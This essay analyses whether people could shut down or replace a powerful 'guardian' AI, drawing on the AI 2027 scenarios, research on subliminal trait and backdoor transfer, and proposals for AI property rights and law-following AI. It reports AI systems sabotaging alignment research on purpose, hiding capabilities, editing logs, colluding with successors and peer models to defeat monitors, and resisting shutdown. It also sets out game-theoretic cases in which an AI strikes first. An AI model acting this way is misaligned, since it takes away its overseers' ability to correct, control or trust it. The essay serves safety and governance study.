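American lawmakers have begun to treat the ability to switch off AI systems as something companies might lose. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Such a law could stop a company from carelessly building a system it can't switch off. It would have to take effect before the guardian gained control of its own hardware, because after that the company might be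 unable to shut it down even if ordered to.

Public dependence, which Rost expects to grow, would also be a greater obstacle. OpenAI could wait to retire GPT-4o until few people still chose it over GPT-5.2, but people would have no alternative to a single guardian that protects everyone. A principal could test a replacement beforehand and reject it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but would then still depend on the current guardian.

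Storage would also look different to the guardian, because Opus 3 had no power to give up when it retired. A guardian that could resist anyone would be unable to act at all once it let people switch off all its copies and store the weights. It would then depend on people to protect the weights and perhaps run them again, with no way to make them keep the bargain. It could keep a few computers running as insurance, but then it would not have been fully dismissed.

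## A successor model as the replacement: Agent-4 and Agent-5

If people couldn't switch off a guardian themselves, a newer AI might be strong enough to remove it. But the best AI researcher available to build that newer AI may be the guardian itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) explores this problem through a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next one. In one ending, a suspect model, Agent-4, designs its own replacement. In the other, people shut Agent-4 down and build a different successor.

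The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it isn't evidence that either ending would happen. It is useful for its detail, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to decide month by month who builds each model, who tests it and who could still turn it off.

### How Agent-4 comes under suspicion

In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's progress in AI research every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where OpenBrain could check the answer. Individual copies are shut down all the time and don't mind it, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and gain influence.

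Agent-4 does not rebel. It expects to design the next model, Agent-5, and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4. It also deliberately does poor work on research that might expose it or lead to its replacement. An older model, Agent-3, supervises Agent-4 and notices that adding random noise to it improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been putting effort into sabotaging them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover far more than its work requires.

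The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor. But the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

### Agent-4 designs its successor

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask Agent-4 about its research, it pretends the work is too complicated for them.

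OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November and has Agents 2, 3 and 4 monitor it. Agents 2 and 3 are too weak to understand what it does, Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Within months, most senior officials rely on its advice. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, and international monitors watch the Americans change over their chips. But the two AI systems have designed Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

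In this ending, people twice replace their most powerful AI without resistance, but neither replacement helps them. The compliance condition shows why Agent-4 would accept dismissal. Suppose resistance would succeed with probability 0.5 and lower its utility by 0.1, so that resisting is worth 0.4. If Agent-5 will carry out Agent-4's wishes, dismissal might be worth 0.9, and Agent-4 complies. If people build a successor with different aims, dismissal might be worth 0, and Agent-4 resists. The Janissaries rebelled against replacements they had not chosen, but an agent that designs its own replacement has little reason to rebel. A lack of resistance is therefore poor evidence that people have ended the old agent's influence.

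### People build a different successor

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, so the copies have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers then isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them the same questions about its work. The versions can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another. Researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this so that it could use the knowledge on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

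Older models such as Agent-3 return to work and help a much larger team of researchers build Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Its goals are still wrong, but people would notice any serious plotting. The government makes up for some of the lost speed by having rival companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The researchers develop Safer-2, which has the goals they intended, by testing training methods on Safer-1 and reading its reasoning. Safer-2 works on Safer-3, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent.

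Five questions decide whether a successor is a real replacement. The table applies them to three of the models.

| | Agent-5 | Safer-1 | Safer-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | Agent-4 | People and older models | Safer-3 |
| Who judges it? | A trusting committee, weaker models and Agent-4 | People who read its reasoning | People, using tests that AIs mostly wrote |
| Does it share the incumbent's flaws? | Yes, by design | Yes, but visibly | Apparently not |
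| Is it strong enough to take over the work? | Yes | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |
| Who can remove it afterwards? | Soon nobody | OpenBrain | Unclear |

Safer-1 is the only model that people could judge for themselves, and it is also the weakest. It could replace Agent-4 because people could still switch Agent-4 off. If a guardian resisted, they would need a successor strong enough to overpower it, and they could not judge that successor in the same way. By the time of Safer-4, AI systems are again building the models and writing most of the tests. The researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. Their confidence depends on Safer-2 having been sound, because an earlier model checks each later one. *AI 2027* concedes that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and presents it as a forecast, not a plan.

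Even the slowdown ending leads to an AI that people can't dismiss. Safer-4 and China's DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, design another Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty between their countries. The treaty takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain Consensus-1, and the new chips can run nothing else. Each country can therefore trust the other to keep its promise, but neither can change its mind. Goertzel's Nanny, by contrast, would have had orders to hand over control after 200 years.

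### Would Agent-4 have gone quietly?

Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, objects that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into armies and governments that have evolved over decades. This is a reasonable objection to the scenario's speed, but it has less force against the way Agent-5 gains power. Agent-5 mostly does so by giving officials good advice until they don't want to work without it.

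A more serious problem for the question of dismissal is that Agent-4 gives up so easily in the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* explains that Agent-4 was patient earlier because it expected to design Agent-5. The committee's vote removes that prospect while Agent-4 is still handling OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so Agent-4 should have become much more willing to fight.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, allows that Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight". Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may shut it down and, like General Tchiani, acts before the order comes, letting Chinese hackers steal its weights. When the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy, the company can stop only its own. Agent-4 later spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments.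 Most of them have no comparable AI, so they would give up more by refusing it than the United States did.

### How much of the building AI already does

A principal that doesn't want the incumbent model to help build its successor has to do without much of the incumbent's labour, and this is becoming harder. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. By "leading", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it. Claude was at least collaborating on about 90 percent of the work, which means doing large pieces under close human direction. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

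Anthropic had already reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. According to The Decoder, more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's products and systems comes from Claude, although the real productivity gain is unclear. Anthropic also wrote that no AI could yet design and develop its successor entirely on its own.

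These figures measure how much work Claude does, not how much it decides. People at Anthropic still choose what to build and whether to release it. OpenBrain's committee also kept the right to decide, but it relied on work that only Agent-4 fully understood. If Anthropic suspected its best model of sabotage, it would have to repeat or recheck a great deal of research without that model's help.

### Why an AI might refuse to build a stronger one

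Gans suggests that the incumbent might not want to build a stronger successor. He starts from the "jungle equilibrium", which he takes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In the jungle, people take from those weaker than them instead of trading with them. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. Nobody can form alliances. The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody could gain by taking more from someone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything.

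Gans then makes strength expensive. The AI starts at strength 0, pays c(y) to reach strength y, and takes whatever people weaker than y own. As an example, suppose the world's resources add up to 1 and people of every strength own equal amounts. The AI is then left with

y − c(y).

If c(y) is y²/4, each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI raises its strength to y = 1 and nets 0.75. If c(y) is y², it stops at y = 0.5 and nets 0.25, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property.

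Gans now assumes that an AI can no longer grow stronger by itself. It can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and to gain power it must switch on one specialised in gaining power. The first AI is then in the same position as the people who switched it on. If its creation is stronger, has different aims and wants more than its creator can protect, the creator loses everything. An AI that only wants to make paperclips would then make none, so it never switches on a power-seeking AI. It does switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that the first AI would stay weak and have to trade with people for what it wanted.

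Gans's argument is reassuring if people fear an AI that keeps making itself stronger, but it also applies to a successor they might want. A successor has to be stronger than the guardian to replace it against its will. If their aims also differ, the guardian has Gans's reason not to build the successor. Agent-4's poor work on research that could lead to its replacement fits this prediction.

Gans considers two objections. The first is that an AI might be better than people at giving its creations exactly the aims it wants. He doubts this, because a power-seeking AI that was unsure whether it had finished its job would have a reason to stay on and gather more power. The second is that an AI might be able to improve itself without building a separate one, and keep its original goals. Gans leaves that possibility open and admits that his conclusion depends on it.

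In the race ending, Agent-4 passes on its aims to its successor, which he doubts is possible. Suppose a stronger successor with the same aims is worth 1 to the incumbent, a successor with other aims is worth 0, and keeping its present position is worth 0.6. The incumbent then builds a successor only when it is more than 60 percent sure that it can pass on its aims. Until then people get no successor, and the one they eventually get serves the incumbent. They get the successor they asked for only if the incumbent values doing what they ask enough, and nobody knows how to guarantee that value, v.

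### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

An incumbent can also pass on its traits without trying to. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet it often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student had different base models.

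The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they retrained all of a student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time. They trained another student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that needs less compute and trains a small addition to the original weights, which stay unchanged. With the smallest possible addition, that student named the cat 87 percent of the time.

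Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their student models mostly lost the new preference when the test began with a different background instruction than in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the original instruction and in 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training. But Feng and colleagues found that complete retraining can also pass on a preference with far more data, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model without LoRA. The effect is real, but developers can't easily predict when it will be strong.

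*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up a hidden backdoor or a tendency to hack in this way, again only with certain set-ups. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher made a well-behaved student misbehave even though another model had filtered the misaligned answers out of the training data. The student was less misaligned than its teacher. A company that let a suspect model write training data for its successor therefore couldn't rely on a filter to keep the fault out.

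Using a different base model for the student reduces how much of the teacher's traits it picks up. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains that telling a teacher model to love cats pushes its internal activity in a particular direction, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher generates learns to predict them partly by shifting in the same direction. These directions are partly specific to each model, so a student with different internals picks up less of the preference.

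Tang and colleagues measured how much less, using models that are tiny by current standards. They counted a run as a transfer if the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any of the comparison students did, which had learned from a teacher without the preference. The rises are in percentage points.

| How teacher and student differ | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs | Largest rise |
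|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Traits usually pass only weakly between unrelated models. Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, so a developer who finds that model A barely affects model B can't assume that B barely affects A. Ordinary text may be riskier than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which preferences passed between different base models through answers to everyday questions, probably because the answers kept faint traces of them that careful readers can often find.

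This makes OpenBrain's return to Agent-3 less safe than it looks. Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3, so going back removes only what Agent-4 learned later. A successor that learned from Agent-3's output could still pick up flaws the two had in common.

### The case for separately trained models

If people can't judge a superhuman AI, a similarly capable AI from another developer might be able to. It would probably have different flaws, it would have no built-in loyalty to the first AI, and it could replace that AI if necessary. This is the best answer to the problem in *AI 2027*, where nearly all of OpenBrain's judges are models related to Agent-4.

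AI Futures Project explores this arrangement in its later scenario. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the rival company Elaris Labs, to test each other. Officials isolate copies of both and give them each other's records. Elara-3 correctly becomes confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3. The human experts find the results ambiguous and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. That is enough for the president, who has another capable model to fall back on.

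Chinese officials in the same story ask their own model, Deep-1, to interpret the results, and it covers for Agent-4. DeepCent made Deep-1 from a stolen copy of Agent-2, an earlier model in Agent-4's line. The two models cooperate because they have struck a bargain, not because they are related. Officials who looked only at ownership would have missed both connections, and might have thought Deep-1 was an independent judge because it belongs to a different company in a rival country.

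Models that share no goals could still side with each other. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems cooperate despite having different goals, because they prefer sharing the world to fighting over it. Current models may side with each other even without such a bargain, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found in 2026 that leading models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown without being asked.

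A second judge that is only partly independent of the first also helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of two judges misses a hidden fault 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If half of each judge's misses have a common cause, such as training data from the same older model, both miss it about 11 percent of the time. Adding more judges with the same background cannot bring that rate below 10 percent.

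To believe that two models are independent, people would need a record of what each had learned from. Being built by separate companies does not make models independent, because developers now use AI models to write training data, filter it and grade the results. If two companies bought data from the same third company's model, their own models could both inherit its flaws. Outside inspectors would have to trace each model's training data and starting weights. Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company, which could make such inspection easier, though the tracing would still be a large job.

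The incumbent also must not control the evidence. Agent-4 could edit its own logs because it helped to run OpenBrain's security, so the records would have to be on systems that it had never managed. The judges should answer the same questions in isolation, as Agent-4's saved copies did when they contradicted one another. People could test the judges by giving them models with planted faults and counting how many of the faults they report. A good score would show that a judge can find faults, but not that it would report one when it could gain by keeping quiet.

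The successor would have to be ready before anyone needed it, and people would need a way to remove it too, for instance by keeping its computers under separate control and an older model in reserve. This takes more time than OpenBrain had in *AI 2027*, where its lead was two months when the committee voted. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal from Kokotajlo's group, would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Kokotajlo discusses the plan in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

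## Property and contract rights for AI as a substitute for punishment

If people can neither switch off a guardian nor build a successor strong enough to remove it, they might still give it reasons to behave well. Legal scholars have suggested letting AI systems own property and trade, so that they would be worse off if they fought people. They have also suggested designing AI systems to obey the law whether or not anyone can punish them. Both ideas respond to doubts about whether ordinary penalties would work on an AI.

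### What a fine or a deletion takes away

A principal whose human agent misbehaves can end the relationship, seek a legal penalty such as a fine or prison, or damage the agent's reputation. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that these measures would work as well on an AI. An AI does not by default value money or personal freedom, and it may not care about its reputation. Ending the relationship doesn't depend on what the AI values, but it can be expensive when the AI does important work, and the AI might resist.

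Developers could give an AI a desire for money or freedom so that penalties would hurt. Kolt thinks this could backfire, because an AI that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that principals who want to change an AI's incentives must either know what motivates it or assume that it responds as people do.

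However, a fine could leave an AI worse off even if it didn't value money for its own sake. Computing power helps with almost any long-term goal, so losing some would set an AI back whether it wanted to cure cancer or make paperclips. The more immediate problem is that AI systems currently own nothing, so the company that owns them would pay any fine.

Deleting one copy of an AI may also not deter theft if the AI can run as many copies. Suppose that 100 copies work towards the same goal and each contributes 1 to it. One of them can steal computing power worth 5 to the goal, and people catch and delete the thief 90 percent of the time. The expected loss is 0.9, less than the gain of 5, so the theft advances the goal. If people deleted all 100 copies, the expected loss would be 90 and the theft would set the goal back. But if a single hidden copy survived and could easily restart the rest,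 the loss would again be small. A copy that cared about its own survival would fear deletion more, but the copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* did not mind being shut down one at a time.

### Why each side strikes first

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think today's law would push people and capable AI systems into war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider an AI whose goals differ somewhat from people's. It is strong enough to have some chance of escaping control, but not strong enough to fight a war without risk.

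Under present law, this AI is somebody's property. Its owner is allowed to shut it down or retrain it, and has reason to do so because a model that shares 80 percent of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 percent. Either step would end the AI's pursuit of its own goals. The police and the government would support the owner, so the AI has a reason to disempower all of them.

Each side can attack or leave the other alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

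| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people stay peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI therefore attacks whatever it expects people to do, and people reason the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side ends up with 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000.

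Threatening the AI with punishment does not deter it from attacking. It already expects people to shut it down if they can, however well it behaves, and they have no worse penalty to threaten it with.

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They think this may be accurate for copies that share their goals and can coordinate. It also means that penalizing one copy penalizes only a small part of the player. They admit that their results depend partly on the payoffs. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the hardest case to solve.

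### A right not to be deleted

People could promise not to delete the AI or change its goals, while still making it work for them. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which this arrangement has a payoff of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people. The AI then prefers obeying to a war, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

This peace is fragile. If controlling the AI were worth 3,999 to people in total, they would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AI from fighting. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would rather leave the AI alone. The AI would then do better by attacking them.

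The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people give something up with every protection they grant and could later take it back. Its doubts would grow if people expected it to become stronger, since they would want to act against it while they could still win. A general has the same problem if he suspects that the ruler will jail him once he gives up his troops.

### Trade that a war would end

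Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts and perhaps everyone who might sue. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights would stop people from confiscating the payment, and the right to sue would stop them from setting the price by threatening to destroy the AI.

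In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. People also have a reason to keep their promise, because trade makes them richer, whereas they only lose by honoring a right not to be deleted.

The calculation ignores the chance that trade will stop for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that discounting future gains would in general only increase the number of trades needed. If each trade has a 1 percent chance of being the last, the AI can expect about 100 trades, worth 300 in total, even if there is no limit on how many could take place. Peace is worth at least 5,000 only if that chance is no higher than 0.06 percent.

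The result also depends on whether an attacker keeps its earnings from earlier trades. In a shorter, three-round example, each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack 10. Trading every time earns the AI 12. If it trades twice and then attacks, the model counts only the 10 from the attack, as if the AI had lost the 8 it earned earlier. If it kept the 8, it would have 18, so it would attack in the last round. People would expect this and attack in the round before, and by the same reasoning the war would start at once. Salib and Goldstein do note that peace requires a game with no fixed last round. Even then, the AI should compare an attack with the trade still to come, so a long history of profitable trade does not protect people if the AI expects to need them less in future.

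Even when trade is very profitable, each side has a reason to attack if it expects the other to attack. With the payoffs above, the value of future trade determines how much each side can fear an attack before peace breaks down.

| Value of future trade to the AI | AI keeps the peace if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could take everything such a system produces, so choosing to pay for it would be a believable sign that they wanted peace, because they would be spending money they didn't have to spend.

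They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the groups studied differed far less in ability than people and a superintelligence would.

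### Penalties for an AI with something to lose

Courts could fine an AI that owned property or bar it from some kinds of business, and they could fit the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to deter AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how much the offence helped the AI to become ungovernable, because these offences may do no harm at first.

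Property and contract rights increase the penalty a principal can credibly threaten, up to a point. In the model from the first section, the most a principal can take from an agent is b − (p − c), where b is the value of the agent's present position, p is its probability of winning if it resists, and c is the cost of resisting. Suppose the right to own property and trade raises b from 0.5 to 0.8, while c is still 0.1. For an AI that would win with probability 0.5, the largest credible penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.4. For one that would win with probability 0.9, it is still 0.

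Property and contract rights could also make dismissal easier. A guardian that gave up its post could keep its property, go on trading and sue if people broke the terms of its retirement. Myerson's leader had trouble making credible promises because he answered to no third party. A court could fill that role as long as people obeyed its rulings.

But the rights would also restrict what people could do to a dismissed guardian. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining an AI as an attack, and the peace they propose depends on people giving up the power to do either at will. People could still end the guardian's contract, but the guardian would continue to exist and keep its wealth and perhaps much of its strength.

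Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that people could never take the rights back. They expect that people would unite to do so after something terrible, such as an AI's failed attempt to seize power. That is plausible, but it doesn't help if the attempt succeeds. An AI also has less reason to rely on its rights if it expects people to cancel them in a panic, even over something another AI did.

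### When the AI is far stronger

These arguments concern AI systems of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity reliably and with little effort: "We are dead either way." But they argue that even an AI far more capable than people might still need them, because of comparative advantage, so a guardian superintelligence would not necessarily fall into this group.

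Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, even though Betty is slower, because Alice would give up $500 in fees by doing the return herself. Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers. It might hire people to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better, because it would rather spend its computing time on primes.

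However, comparative advantage explains only why Alice hires Betty instead of doing the work herself, not why she pays Betty instead of robbing her. Suppose that repairing a server would take computing time in which the AI could find 100 primes. Paying a person to do it would cost the AI the equivalent of only 10 primes, so it would save 90. But the person also uses energy and land. If the AI could use these to find more than 90 primes, it would do better to take them and repair the server itself.

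Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger in the case of energy. An AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion, and then be short mainly of specialised chips, which people don't need to survive. That might happen, but people would be relying on the AI never wanting much of anything that keeps them alive.

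Salib and Goldstein argue that war destroys the gains from trade partly because it kills the workers. But an AI could seize control without killing people and force them to go on working for it, as conquerors have often done. They also point out that if people were free to destroy AI systems, the contracts people offered them would resemble threats. The same would be true of offers from an AI that was free to destroy people.

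People would then depend on being able to damage something the AI wanted. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that destroys 20 percent of all resources. Fighting is worth 40 percent of the original total to each side, so each would prefer a settlement that gave it more. The table extends this to a stronger AI.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Value of war to the AI | Most that people could keep by agreement |
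|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

Once the AI is almost certain to win, people's share depends mainly on how much a war would destroy. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which might hurt the AI much more than people. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also help. Both are easier to build than a force that could defeat a superintelligence, but they work only if the AI can't disable them first. A guardian would be well placed to disable them, since protecting chip factories from sabotage would probably be part of its job.

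### Laws that AI systems need among themselves

Even 2 percent of a vastly richer world could be more than people have today. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live well on such a share without being useful to anyone. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among vastly superior robots to retiring in another country. A person choosing where to retire has few skills to sell and need not share the local people's values, but wants them to respect property. Hanson expects people to have a long and prosperous future if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people.

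Property rights for robots would protect people even after people had lost their comparative advantage. The robots would leave people's savings alone because they would need secure property themselves, and robbing one group of owners might make the others feel less safe.

One objection is that AI systems could agree on laws that exclude people. Before the American Civil War, for example, courts in the southern states enforced contracts between free people while treating enslaved people as property, and this legal order lasted for generations. AI systems could draw an even clearer line between themselves and people, so that no AI system would need to fear being excluded next.

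Robbing one group can still hurt others who do business with it. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. This supports Hanson's argument, although the damage did not stop the Inquisition.

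People's safety depends on how closely their affairs are tied to those of the AI systems. Suppose the AI systems could gain 10 by seizing all human property, but would lose 4 that people owed them. The seizure might also lead them to rob one another, in which case they would lose 100. They would leave people alone if they thought the chance of this was at least 6 percent. A clear legal line between people and AI systems makes them less likely to rob one another after a seizure, while mixed ownership and large debts owed by people increase what they would lose from one.

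The argument does not apply to a single guardian, which would have no equals and so would not need law to keep the peace with them. A commenter on Hanson's post objects that the argument requires many competing AI systems and laws that prevent any of them from taking central control. Several guardians might meet these conditions if they didn't merge or form an alliance.

Others doubt that law should come before values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that an AI that wanted people to do well would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let people live in peace with strangers whom their distant ancestors might have killed on sight. That is a good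 reason not to insist on identical values, but people developed these methods for dealing with other people, who could usually harm them in return.

### Obedience to law by design

An AI could instead obey the law because its makers designed it to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously follows a set of human laws as if they applied to it as they do to a person, even if its principal would like it to break them.

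O'Keefe and his colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI could then be accountable under the law without all the rights of a person. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs rights, because they think duties cannot deter an AI that has no rights to lose. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, since an AI that is truly motivated to obey the law does not need deterring.

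In the compliance condition, built-in obedience is a form of v, the value of obeying for its own sake, so it works even when p is 1, as long as developers manage to give the AI a strong enough motive. A commenter on Hanson's post asks why developers who could do this wouldn't also give the AI other good values. One reason to choose law is that people can change it later. A law-following guardian whose term was set by statute would have to accept an amendment to that statute, unlike Goertzel's AI Nanny.

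The guardian might still influence the amendment by lawfully persuading legislators to extend its term. It could also find a clever reading of the statute under which its dismissal was invalid, so it would need to accept a court's interpretation even when it was sure its own was better.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that before a government gives AI agents government power, it should check that they will obey the law even when told not to. This would stop a president from using a guardian to seize power illegally, but it would also mean that the guardian could refuse an illegal order to step down. A statute could reduce this danger by naming who may dismiss the guardian and requiring the guardian to stop work before disputing the order. If AI systems had the right to sue over their own destruction, the statute would have to specify whether shutting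 down a guardian was an exception.

Researchers are still working out the basic idea. More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met in August 2025 to discuss it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, but don't claim that the participants agreed. Salib is one of the report's many co-authors, and a government could combine his approach with O'Keefe's.

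If these approaches were combined, each could contribute less. In the earlier example, an agent that was certain to win accepted a retirement worth 0.45 only if v was at least 0.45. If property and the right to trade raised the value of retirement to 0.6, a v of 0.3 would be enough. Property can contribute this much only if the guardian believes that people will respect its rights after it gives up the power to enforce them.
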